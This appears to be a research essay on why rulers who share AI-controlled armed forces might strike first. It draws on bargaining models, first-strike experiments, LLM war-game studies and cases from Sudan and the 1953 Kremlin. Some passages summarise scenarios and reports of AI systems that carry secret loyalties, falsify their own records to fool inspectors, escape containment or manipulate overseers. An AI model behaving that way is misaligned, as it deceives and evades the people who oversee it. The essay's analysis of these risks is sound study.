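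R also depends on the future, and AI could shift the balance of strength quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a company whose AI systems make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. In Powell's account of bargaining, sudden jumps in strength can cause a war. At that pace of progress, such jumps might come within months instead of decades, and Ada would have a reason to strike before Bruno's next upgrade.

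### Whose orders do the drones obey?

A ruler who commands drones instead of soldiers may still doubt their loyalty, which depends on who trained the software. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that each generation could pass on this loyalty until it reached the military. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide what they will do until a certain moment. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but it expected advanced AI to make hidden loyalties much harder to find.

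Suppose Ada thinks there is a one-in-four chance that her drones secretly obey Bruno and would turn on her if she attacked. F falls to 60 and W to 22.5, while R and S stay the same. Her break-even belief rises from 0.4 to 0.64, so doubt about her own force makes her less likely to attack.

Expecting to lose control of a force is more dangerous than doubting whether it will obey. If Ada trusts her drones today but expects Bruno's engineers to tamper with them during next month's update, she has a reason to use them while they still obey her.

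Ada's force might also act without orders. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some development of new models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These were unarmed software agents, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a military system would misbehave. But it does mean Ada cannot treat the chance of an unordered attack by her force or Bruno's as zero.

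The possibility of software failure also makes events harder to interpret. If Bruno's robots start moving towards his co-ruler's house, he can say that the software failed. He would say this if it were true, but also if he were attacking and needed ten more minutes.

### Inspectors and enforcers

Rulers might use AI to settle these doubts. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, in which outside experts examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. If co-rulers did this, Bruno's experts could look inside the system that flies Ada's drones, and they might find the flaws they would need for an attack.

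In published scenarios, such inspections mostly fail when the system under inspection is more capable than the inspector. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, the US government has two systems test each other. The more capable one, which is hiding its aims, has already altered its own records and casts suspicion on the other, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect China's main AI system and offer tests for it. The Chinese government runs the tests with its own older models, which report that nothing is wrong. *AI 2027* also describes a successful inspection, in which a company makes its model reason in plain English and the staff read the reasoning and see what the model is planning. These stories show what their writers consider plausible, and in each of them inspection depends on whether people can understand the system's reasoning.

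Counting weapons will not end co-rulers' fear of surprise attack, because some weapons may be hidden. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect each side in a US–Chinese agreement to hide some computers from inspectors, but they think this would do little harm at first, since a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the original computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. Co-rulers have less room for error, because a small hidden force may be enough for a coup.

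The same work suggests that AI might make lie detectors reliable. With such a detector, Ada and Bruno could end the fear spiral by each answering one question. But each would want to know who built it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China would not trust an American detector, and China's own AI might have tampered with a Chinese one.

A more ambitious idea in *AI 2027* would give rivals something like the common power that Hobbes thought they lacked. The two sides design an AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. They then replace their old chips at the same pace. If one side breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of the chips are new, it has to fight 30 per cent of its own machines as well as all of its rival's.

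The earlier model of surprise attack can estimate the effect on co-rulers. In that model, an attacker's drones count for 1.5 times their number and the victim's for half. Ada and Bruno each have 100 drones, and some of Ada's now enforce the treaty against her.

| Share of drones that enforce the treaty | Ada's chance of winning if she strikes first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 43% |
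| 70% | 27% |

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody can build such an enforcer today, and that it would become feasible only when people can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. In one of the two endings of their story, the AI systems that negotiate the treaty secretly serve their own goals, and the enforcer they design eventually kills almost everybody.

Even in a stable balance, where an attack would be pointless, the rulers would still have to agree on matters such as who governs the capital. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China delay AI that far surpasses human abilities until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. A critic replied in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains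 in detail how governments could see each other's computers and destroy them if necessary, but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together.

### Two illustrations

The table combines some of these changes. The numbers are invented and serve only to show how far the break-even belief could move.

| | R | F | W | S | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
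| Pessimistic illustration | 100 | 90 | 40 | −20 | 0.14 |
| Optimistic illustration | 110 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 0.77 |

In the pessimistic case, Ada can attack without accomplices and take over some of Bruno's robots, an open fight does less damage, and the loser cannot regain power. The rise in F alone would lower the break-even belief to 0.25, a larger drop than either of the other two changes would cause. If F rose by more than another ten points, Ada would gain by attacking even a ruler she trusted completely.

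When the threshold is this low, small risks can together be enough to reach it. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bruno will attack on purpose and a separate 5 per cent chance that his robots will attack because of a fault or an intruder. The chance of at least one of these is 14.5 per cent, just above her break-even belief of 14.3 per cent. In the running example, the two risks together would not have reached her threshold.

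In the optimistic case, dispersed command systems and the threat of retaliation lower F, the victim of a surprise attack keeps something, and the rulers save money on guards because they can inspect one another. R − F is 50 and W − S is 15, so the arrangement also passes Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test of whether it can survive a little doubt. The other two cases fail that test.

Automation alone could bring about most of the pessimistic changes. Several of the optimistic ones need the rulers to agree on inspections or shared controls while they still trust one another enough to do so. Forethought suggests they might, because a leader who does not yet know who will be able to seize power has reason to want safeguards. It also expects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent many attempts. Fewer opportunities would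 also mean fewer outright aggressors to start a fear spiral.

### Committees in published scenarios

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the US government merges the leading AI companies into one project under an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The members fear one another. Some fantasise about taking over and justify it as a precaution. One executive worries that the president will order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally, and concludes, "We have to act before he does." The president has the same worry about the company's chief executive.

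Nobody acts, for several reasons. Some members have scruples. Others fear betrayal by the AI systems or by allies who lose their nerve, and they do not want to deceive the researchers whose work may be saving their lives. The researchers can read the models' reasoning, so they would probably notice a hidden loyalty.

The members then turn these informal checks into rules. The whole committee must approve any change to the models' instructions, and its orders outrank those of any individual. The models may not help anyone change the goals of future AI without approval. Every member can also read the records of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask for help in plotting against the others. These rules lower F because a plotter needs accomplices again. The rules also give each member less reason to expect an attack.

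The committee's members share one AI system, whereas Ada, Bruno and Carla each command a separate force. No member can launch a strike alone while the rules hold, but a member who managed to break the rules would face no rival force. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the committee eventually either to return its power to democratic institutions or to keep it for good, perhaps after purging some of its members.

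The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* shows how such a committee could be an illusion. The chief executive expects the government to take control of his company and feels that his "window to act is closing", so he has a company AI secretly train its successors to be loyal to him. He puts off deciding how to use them. He reasons like a ruler who strikes first because his position will only get worse, though he doesn't fear for his life.

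When the government sets up its committee a few weeks later, the executive already has control. Some members consider seizing more power, but the AI system that secretly serves him exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it. Rival executives distrust him and have their own AI systems inspect his. The tests find nothing, and other people attribute the rivals' suspicions to envy. The members keep the peace because they wrongly believe they share control.

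The scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but cannot easily check what goals it has. Members of the project admit that these assumptions are in tension. The scenario also assumes that one company is well ahead and that its chief executive wants power. Project members put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that AI does not take over first. They add that the executive could not tell a loyal AI system from one that was using him and would later turn on him. A ruler who understood this might not risk using AI to seize power.

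A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that anyone could shift so much power without the losers noticing. If the reader is right, the committee's members would discover the takeover before it was complete and have to decide quickly whether to strike while they still could.

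## What people and AI models do in first-strike games

Psychologists and economists have tested whether fear alone makes people strike first, using games in which students play for money and can attack one another. In most of these games an attack costs the attacker something and wins nothing, so players who attack cannot be doing it for profit, which leaves mainly fear and spite as motives.

### A red button

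*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two strangers sit in separate cubicles, each with 1,500 yen and a red button on a computer screen. If neither presses the button within 60 seconds, both keep their money. If someone does, whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and cannot strike back. The instructions avoid words such as "attack" and "defence".

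In the terms used for co-rulers, R is 1,500, F is 1,400 and S is 500. If both players try to press the button, each has about an even chance of pressing it first, so W is about 950. The game is therefore a stag hunt.

About half of the players pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair had a button and so had no attack to fear, and just one in 26 of these players pressed it. Nearly everyone who pressed did so within the first second. Unlike in a duel, waiting does not improve a player's chances in this game, so a player who has decided to strike does best to strike immediately.

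### Did strikes follow the break-even belief?

Later experiments changed the amounts. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), each player received 500 yen and lost 400 if struck. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), 176 students received 1,000 yen each and lost 500 if struck. Striking first still cost 100 yen in both. In a version described in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, a strike cost the attacker 10 game coins and the victim 100.

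The break-even beliefs in the table were calculated for this report from these amounts. The last column shows which choice would have earned more on average against the people who played.

| Experiment | Break-even belief | Players who struck | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first experiment | 0.18 | 50% | strike |
| 2013, second experiment, same payoffs | 0.18 | 30% | strike |
| 2016, one player against another | 0.40 | about 40% | about equal |
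| 2017 | 0.33 | 19% | wait |
| Version with game coins | 0.18 | 57% | strike |

A lower break-even belief should lead to more strikes. The 2013 and 2017 experiments fit this, since striking was rarer when the victim had less to lose. The 2016 experiment does not fit, because it had the highest break-even belief and yet two in five players struck. Its players first rehearsed winning and losing and then had five minutes to think, which may have made the danger more vivid. The comparison is rough because none of these experiments changed only the victim's loss.

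Many of the strikers judged the danger correctly. In the second 2013 experiment, a player could expect to earn about 1,260 yen by striking and 1,200 by waiting, because 30 per cent of rivals struck. In 2017 the fear was excessive, since striking earned about 860 yen on average and waiting about 900.

Attack is risk-dominant in all of these games, so by Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test, restraint should not last in any of them. Yet most players held back in three of the five experiments. Fear led some players who were not outright aggressors to attack, but not all of them. In the 2017 experiment, only five of the 176 players rated a successful strike as more satisfying than mutual restraint, and 14 rated the two equally. But 34 players struck, and half of them preferred mutual restraint. The strikers also reported more worry about the other player, though they answered after the game and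 may have been justifying their attack.

### Players who only wanted protection

Results from the version with game coins suggest that fear explains only some of the strikes. About 32 per cent of players struck a rival who had no button and could not hurt them, compared with 57 per cent when the rival could. Fear can account for the difference of about 24 points, but not for the strikes on harmless rivals, which may come from spite or curiosity.

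The same experimenters then added a blue button. Pressing it cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. In *War or Peace?*, where Americans, Chinese and Japanese played one another, more than half of the players in each country who had pressed the red button switched to the blue one. Only 15 per cent of the 106 Chinese players stayed with the red button against a Japanese opponent, and 24 per cent of the 99 Japanese players did so against a Chinese opponent.

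Co-rulers could try to build something like the blue button, such as a switch that grounds all their forces for a night. The switch would have to ground everyone's forces at once. If Ada could switch off Bruno's robots while keeping her own drones flying, he would have good reason to see this as the start of a coup.

Personality seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia*, players with more paranoid thoughts were more likely to suspect the other player of bad intentions, but not significantly more likely to strike. Some frightened people may submit instead. *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* reports that players given the hormone vasopressin struck first more often than other players, although both groups faced the same payoffs.

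### Three people against one

Rulers seldom decide alone, so it is useful to know whether a council is calmer than a single person. In the 2016 experiment, 399 students played either alone or in groups of three that talked for five minutes and then made one decision. Every member of a group stood to win or lose the same amount as a lone player, so the break-even belief was always 0.40. The test statistics in the article imply the following numbers of strikes, out of 50 in each case:

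| Who decided | Who the opponent was | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 21 |
| One person | Three people | 17 |
| Three people | One person | 36 |
| Three people | Three people | 22 |

Groups struck lone opponents about twice as often as lone players struck one another. The experimenters had instead expected people to fear groups and strike them more often. They suggest that groups wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic. They also note that a group had three times as much money to lose in total.

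Both sides misjudged the danger. Only 34 per cent of lone players struck a group, so groups would have earned slightly more by waiting. But 72 per cent of groups struck a lone player, so lone players should have struck, though most did not. Ada might therefore be in danger from Bruno's war council just when she thinks it has no reason to fear her.

Even the games with six people had only two sides, so these experiments leave open whether a third ruler would restrain the other two, as some of the models suggest.

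### Rockets

The button games last a few seconds, but in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. This loss is so large that even a small suspicion should justify a strike. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness among the players but a strong fear of it, and up to 80 per cent of them struck. They also found that trust could greatly reduce hostility.

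Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In nearly every round, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1 and strike for AU$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier earnings and 90% of any later ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

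Nobody could make money by striking. Players who cared only about money, and were sure that others did too, would have bought no rockets and kept the peace. The results were different:

| Version of the game | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Neither sees the other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and both can see it | 21 of 30 (70%) |
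| The same head start, but the players also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. The leader struck in 13 of them, nine times as soon as the lead appeared. One reason to strike is fear of falling behind later. Another is to save money, since a leader who expected the race to continue could pay AU$1 a round to stay safe or AU$1.50 once to end it. Powell makes the same point about the cost of endless deterrence.

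Hiding the rockets made a strike risky, since the rival might be just as well armed. In the terms used for co-rulers, this lowers F and raises the break-even belief. One player was ahead in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, and none of those players struck. Players bought about as many rockets as when the rockets were visible, so secrecy reduced the fighting but not the arms race.

This is awkward for co-rulers who hope inspections will make them safer. An inspector who counts Ada's drones every week also tells Bruno when she falls behind. Inspections of whether her drones can take off, or whom they obey, may not have this effect, but the experiment did not test them.

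A half-rocket lead was more dangerous than a large one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in that version came when the players were only half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a much stronger side has little to fear from waiting. Another possible explanation is that calmer players lasted long enough to build a larger gap.

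Trade raised the value of peace. In the version with trade, players could divide AU$7 in every round, and peaceful pairs nearly always split it equally, so each player received AU$3.50 instead of what the round would otherwise have paid. A player who struck lost all further trade, which lowers F relative to R, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent.

Most players who bought rockets said afterwards that they wanted insurance, and fewer than 5 per cent said they meant to strike, but their opponents could not tell the two motives apart.

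### Fighting a rival who is growing stronger

Ada may also attack because she expects Bruno to become stronger, even if she is sure he will not attack her. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) removed the fear of attack from its game by letting only the declining player start a fight.

In each of two stages, the rising player offers the declining one part of 10 tokens. The declining player accepts or fights for all 20. Fighting costs each side 5 tokens, and the declining player wins 80 per cent of the time in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. An early fight is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so a declining player who cares only about expected winnings should always fight early. The economists then changed one feature at a time:

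| Version | Value of fighting early | What the theory predicts | Early fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | fight | 57% |
| Declining player wins 70% at first | 9 | peace | 41% |
| Rising player's later offer is binding | 11 | peace | 44% |
| Players can chat before each game | 11 | fight | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 games | 11 | fight | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | peace | 27% |
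| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | fight | 72% |

Higher payoffs from fighting led to more fights, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that players will either always fight or never fight, and people were far less consistent. They fought too often where peace was in both players' interest, partly because they rejected offers that seemed unfair. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, only 8 per cent fought. Binding promises helped less than they should have, since the rising player often offered too little, and nearly a third of declining players fought even when offered enough.

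Conversation worked better than binding promises, although the theory predicts that it has no effect. Two minutes of chat cut early fighting by about half, and many pairs agreed on an equal split. Fearon thought that rivals in a stag hunt could easily reach peace by talking. This result partly supports his view, though the declining player here had no reason to fear being tricked.

### From students to rulers

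All of these players risked small sums, such as 1,000 yen. The average student earned about US$24 in the arms race experiment and about US$10 in the preventive war experiment. A co-ruler who loses may be killed, and stakes that high might make people more careful or might make waiting unbearable.

The players were also mostly anonymous strangers. Co-rulers know one another, and the effects of trust, repeated play and conversation suggest that this should make them safer. But rulers, unlike students, have fought their way to the top of a government, so there may be more outright aggressors among them.

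In games that isolate fear, a player gains nothing by striking, and nobody wins lasting power. A co-ruler who defeats a rival, however, may gain half the country. The experiments therefore show that fear alone can cause attacks, but their attack rates cannot be taken as the probability that a co-ruler moved by both fear and ambition would attack.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

Rulers with AI-controlled force would probably ask AI for advice too, so how AI models behave in a crisis also matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played 21 games against one another or themselves, with 329 turns in all.

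In each turn, both models assessed the rival, forecast its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

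Both sides made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times in the whole study, twice in the scenario built on fear of a first strike. In one of these games, Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn. In the other, a five-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Just before this, Gemini had written that its opponent's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat.

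Two cases in a few short games are weak evidence that fear of a first strike is especially dangerous for AI models. Payne's scenarios also mix fear with greed. The rivals compete for territory, every game ended with a winner, and no table of payoffs makes mutual restraint the best outcome for both. So nobody can calculate the break-even belief, the estimated chance of attack above which striking first is the better choice, or say whether a model's estimate exceeded it.

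The earlier tests that Payne reviews have related problems. In 2025 he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them. A prisoner's dilemma rewards betrayal whether or not a player fears the rival, so it cannot isolate fear. A more direct test of fear would give a model the rules of the red button game, with and without a button for the rival, and vary the victim's loss.

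### Asking a model whether to strike

Suppose Ada describes the robots at the depot to an AI adviser and asks what to do. Payne's results suggest three ways its advice could make a fight more likely.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, Ada's staff could change a model's advice by telling it that Bruno might move before morning.

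The models could choose from eight ways to give ground, ranging from a minor concession to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make models unwilling to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Ada and Bruno may need a concession, such as an extra province or a larger share of the revenue, to avoid a fight, and an AI adviser that behaves like these models might never propose one.

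Models also misread restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory when it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Claude's announcements were reliable when little was at stake, but in nuclear exchanges it usually went further than it had announced. If Bruno knew that Ada's adviser behaved like this, he would have little reason to believe a reassuring message it wrote for her.

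Some of this aggression may come from Payne's framing. The laboratory experimenters kept words such as "attack" out of their instructions, whereas Payne asked the models to act as leaders in a nuclear crisis and made one side's leader inclined to take risks. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Payne's three models all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

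Bruno's fear depends on what he thinks Ada's adviser will tell her. If he expects her to follow its advice and thinks there is an even chance it will recommend a strike, he puts the probability that she strikes at 0.5. This is above the break-even belief of 0.4 in the running example, so he should strike, even if Ada would have rejected the advice. If both rulers use the same model, he could ask it what it would advise her. But its advice to her would depend on how her staff had described the robots, and he does not know what they wrote.

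## Rulers who shared armed power

The students in these experiments risked only a few dollars, and the AI models had nothing at stake. Real rulers who shared armed power risked their lives, but nobody can rerun those events with one payoff changed. The closest case to Ada and Bruno is Sudan, where two generals, each with his own army, ruled together from 2019 until they went to war in April 2023.

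### Two generals in one capital

General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led Sudan's regular army. General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force from the western region of Darfur. Rift Valley Institute's *Hemedti Challenges SAF's Control over Sudan* (2023) traces the RSF to 2013, when the intelligence service assembled it, largely from Darfuri Arab militias, to fight rebels. In 2017 the president, Omar al-Bashir, took direct control of it to counterbalance the army and the intelligence service.

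In April 2019, Hemedti, who led the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), joined the army in removing Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan became head of the council that then governed Sudan, and Hemedti became his deputy. Burhan could not simply dismiss Hemedti, despite outranking him, because the RSF had an estimated 100,000 men by then. The two generals shared power with civilian politicians until October 2021, when they removed the civilians in a coup.

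Hage Ali and Ali (2023) write in *Generals in Their Labyrinth* that the two men competed from the start but kept their alliance going to resist the protesters who wanted civilian rule. Paine thinks this kind of common threat holds elites together, but it did not hold these two together for long. Hemedti came to see the coup as a mistake because it had let Bashir's old supporters regain influence, and he moved closer to the civilian parties.

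### How fast to merge two armies

In December 2022 the generals and some of the civilian parties signed a Framework Agreement, which promised a civilian government and the merger of the RSF into the regular army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, and the RSF wanted up to ten. Until then, Burhan insisted that Hemedti report to him, while Hemedti wanted to answer to a civilian.

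Hage Ali and Ali write that the merger would have ended Hemedti's influence. His soldiers were the only guarantee of his share of power, and if he gave them up, nobody could hold Burhan to a promise. This commitment problem helps explain why the two sides argued so much about the merger's schedule.

Suppose that Hemedti had a 50% chance of winning a fight before the merger and none after it, with his chance falling evenly in between. Suppose also that the generals renewed their bargain every year and that a fight would destroy a fifth of what they shared. By Powell's rule, one side's chance of winning must then shift by at least 25 percentage points between one bargain and the next to cause a war. Hemedti's chance would fall by 25 points a year in a two-year merger, but by only 5 in a ten-year merger. These numbers are invented, but they show why Hemedti might accept a slow merger and fight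 to stop a fast one. A slow merger would also have been dangerous, because it would have left two armies in one capital for ten years.

### The last week

Reuters interviewed nearly a dozen people in the army, the RSF, the government and foreign embassies about the days before the war. The EastAfrican published Reuters' reconstruction on 29 April 2023 as *How Sudan's military factions set path to war as mediation stalled*.

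The generals last met on 8 April, at a farm outside Khartoum, the capital. Burhan asked Hemedti to withdraw his forces from al-Fasher, a city in Darfur, and to stop moving troops into Khartoum, as he had been doing for weeks. Hemedti asked Burhan to remove Egyptian forces from the Merowe air base, because Egypt was Burhan's ally and Hemedti feared its forces might attack him. The two then spoke privately and, according to two mediators, appeared to agree to calm things down. They planned to talk again the next day but never did.

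Over the following week, both sides prepared to fight. The air force used coordinates from the army to study the locations of RSF camps, and a small committee of senior generals planned for a conflict. The RSF recruited more gunmen at Soba, a military camp in the south of the city, and at other camps.

The mediators called both men to a meeting at the presidential offices at 10 am on 15 April. Shooting started at Soba at about 8.30. Neither general came, but this proves little about their intentions, since the fighting had already begun. An adviser to Hemedti said that the first shots woke the RSF troops at Soba, who looked over the walls and saw army cannons nearby. The adviser also said that another force was gathering around Hemedti's home. Reuters could not verify this account or establish who fired first, and each side blamed the other. Within two weeks the fighting had killed at least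 512 people.

### Fear or ambition

Most of what the generals did in those months has two explanations:

| What happened | If the motive was fear | If the motive was ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Hemedti moved troops into Khartoum | He wanted protection from arrest | He wanted to be able to seize the capital |
| The air force located the RSF's camps | Burhan wanted to be able to answer an attack | Burhan wanted to be able to launch one |
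| Hemedti asked for Egyptian forces to leave Merowe | He feared an air attack | He wanted Burhan weaker before a fight |
| They could not agree on the merger | Each feared ending up at the other's mercy | Each wanted control of the state |

Some evidence supports fear as the explanation. The Rift Valley Institute reports that both sides increasingly saw the talks as a struggle for their own survival. A senior diplomat involved in the mediation thought there was room for agreement, but neither man wanted to back down first. That would be surprising if either had been set on war from the beginning. But the diplomat may have been wrong, and a general who had decided to attack would also have had reason to appear open to a deal.

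The generals' record points to ambition as a motive. They had already overthrown two governments, and they had a great deal to win or lose. Assal (2023), in *War in Sudan 15 April 2023*, notes that the army and the RSF both owned banks, import companies and flour mills. He also writes that, before the 2021 coup, military leaders feared they would lose their privileges and face prosecution for war crimes if they handed power to civilians. Such a fear makes losing office worse, so it lowers S even when no attack is imminent.

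A third party may have set the two men against each other, much as Carla's insult did with Ada and Bruno in the model of provocation. Hemedti's adviser and civilian politicians blamed Bashir's supporters, who opposed the Framework Agreement. A few days before the war, one of Bashir's former prime ministers told a crowd that they were readier than before to take up arms. These accusers were enemies of Bashir's supporters, and Reuters could not establish whether Bashir or his former prime minister had any role.

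If either general planned a surprise attack, it did not bring a quick victory. The RSF did better than expected in Khartoum, as did the army in Darfur. By early May more than 700,000 people had fled their homes, and in August Assal saw no sign of significant advances by either side. Both generals therefore got something like W, the payoff from an open fight. Had they foreseen this, there should have been a division of power that both preferred to war, since surprise gained little and the war was very destructive. Perhaps one of them expected a quick win, or neither trusted the other to keep a bargain. In May 2023 the Rift Valley Institute could not tell whether either leader had decided on war or whether the build-up had led to it by accident.

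### Allies who purge one another

Sudan was also one of the main cases from which Roessler developed his account of African regimes in which several factions control the state's armed force. *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (Roessler 2016) covers the earlier events there, drawing partly on interviews with political figures from Darfur. Bashir and his colleague Ali Osman Taha came to fear that the network of Hassan al-Turabi, an Islamist leader who had helped bring the regime to power, would take over the government. The regime split along ethnic and regional lines and lost the Darfuri go-betweens who had helped it contain a previous rebellion.

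When war broke out in Darfur in 2003, Sudan's government armed Arab militias to fight in it, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of those militias. President Omar al-Bashir then used the RSF to guard against a coup, but its commander helped to overthrow him. Bashir's precautions against his partners in power thus helped to give the next rulers an armed partner.

To find out whether such cases were typical, Roessler used the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which records which ethnic groups have a share of central power in each country. He added his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. He could then compare what happened to groups whose members had helped a ruler take power with what happened to other groups in government. In his book he tests the argument across thirty-five African countries.

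Roessler's 2011 article found that rulers exclude the allies who brought them to power more often than they exclude other partners. In the first three years after a purge, the former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the government. Roessler concludes that rulers who exclude such partners trade the risk of a coup for the risk of a civil war.

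A sixteenfold rise could mean an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000, or from 1 in 50 to almost 1 in 3. The comparison may also make allies inside the government look more peaceful than they were, because people who share command of the army can attempt a coup instead of rebelling. And rulers did not purge allies at random. If they removed those who were already the most likely to turn on them, some would have rebelled even without being purged.

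None of this shows whether a ruler who carried out a purge was frightened or greedy. Interviews can help, but people who struck first have a strong motive to say they were afraid. When Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, he claimed that President Milton Obote had held a secret meeting to plan the disarming of every soldier outside two ethnic groups. Amin may have believed this, but he would have needed a similar justification even if he had only wanted to be president.

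Some rulers do keep sharing power. In work with David Ohls, Roessler found that power-sharing is more likely, and rebellion less likely, when the government and its challengers are both strong. The risk of a coup is also higher then. Partners may keep sharing power because a split would be ruinous, even though each remains able to seize the capital.

### The arrest in the Kremlin

The Soviet leaders of 1953 struck first, and their successors later stopped killing one another. When Stalin died in March, a handful of men took over. Georgii Malenkov headed the government, Viacheslav Molotov the foreign ministry and Nikolai Bulganin the defence ministry, while Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central offices. Lavrentii Beria headed the ministry that ran the political police, with its troops, informers and secret files, and also directed the nuclear weapons programme.

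Joseph Torigian recounts in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* that Beria tried to win favor by freeing Molotov's wife from prison, offering his colleagues perks and easing some of the worst abuses of Stalin's rule. But his colleagues thought that popular reforms would make him too strong, and Khrushchev, whom Beria telephoned constantly, began to ask himself, "Why is there such love shown to me?" Beria's friendliness reassured nobody, because he would also have acted friendly if he were planning to arrest his colleagues.

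Beria's colleagues could not simply vote him out. According to Khrushchev's account in Time's *Khrushchev*, the guards in the next room obeyed Beria and could have arrested everyone at the meeting. Malenkov and Khrushchev also avoided talking at Malenkov's home because they believed Beria was listening. They later learned that he was not.

They turned to the army instead. One marshal refused to help, but General Kirill Moskalenko agreed, and ten other generals and marshals joined him. On 26 June 1953 they waited with guns in a room next to a meeting of the Presidium, the party's top leadership. Khrushchev denounced Beria, who grabbed his hand and asked what was going on. Malenkov pressed a hidden button, and the officers came in. Some members of the Presidium jumped from their seats, apparently because they knew nothing of the plan. Beria was unarmed. The officers hid him until about midnight,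 brought in thirty armed men to replace the Kremlin guards, and drove him away. Tanks entered Moscow, and troops surrounded the police buildings. Six months later, after a summary trial, the new rulers had him shot.

Khrushchev had told Malenkov that special divisions were moving towards Moscow. A CIA study describes a party document that accused Beria of bringing in two police divisions for a coup. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning one. Five days after his arrest, Beria wrote to Malenkov from custody (*Letter from Beria to Malenkov*, 1953), recalling more than ten years of friendship and blaming himself for losing it. Molotov later called the coup story foolishness, but said he and the others had believed it and had no time to investigate: "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk."

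Molotov's reasoning does not require a strong suspicion. Suppose Beria's colleagues would have lost 5 points by removing him if he was harmless, and 45 by waiting if he was hostile. The arrest would then have been justified if they put the chance of an attack above 5 / (5 + 45), or one in ten.

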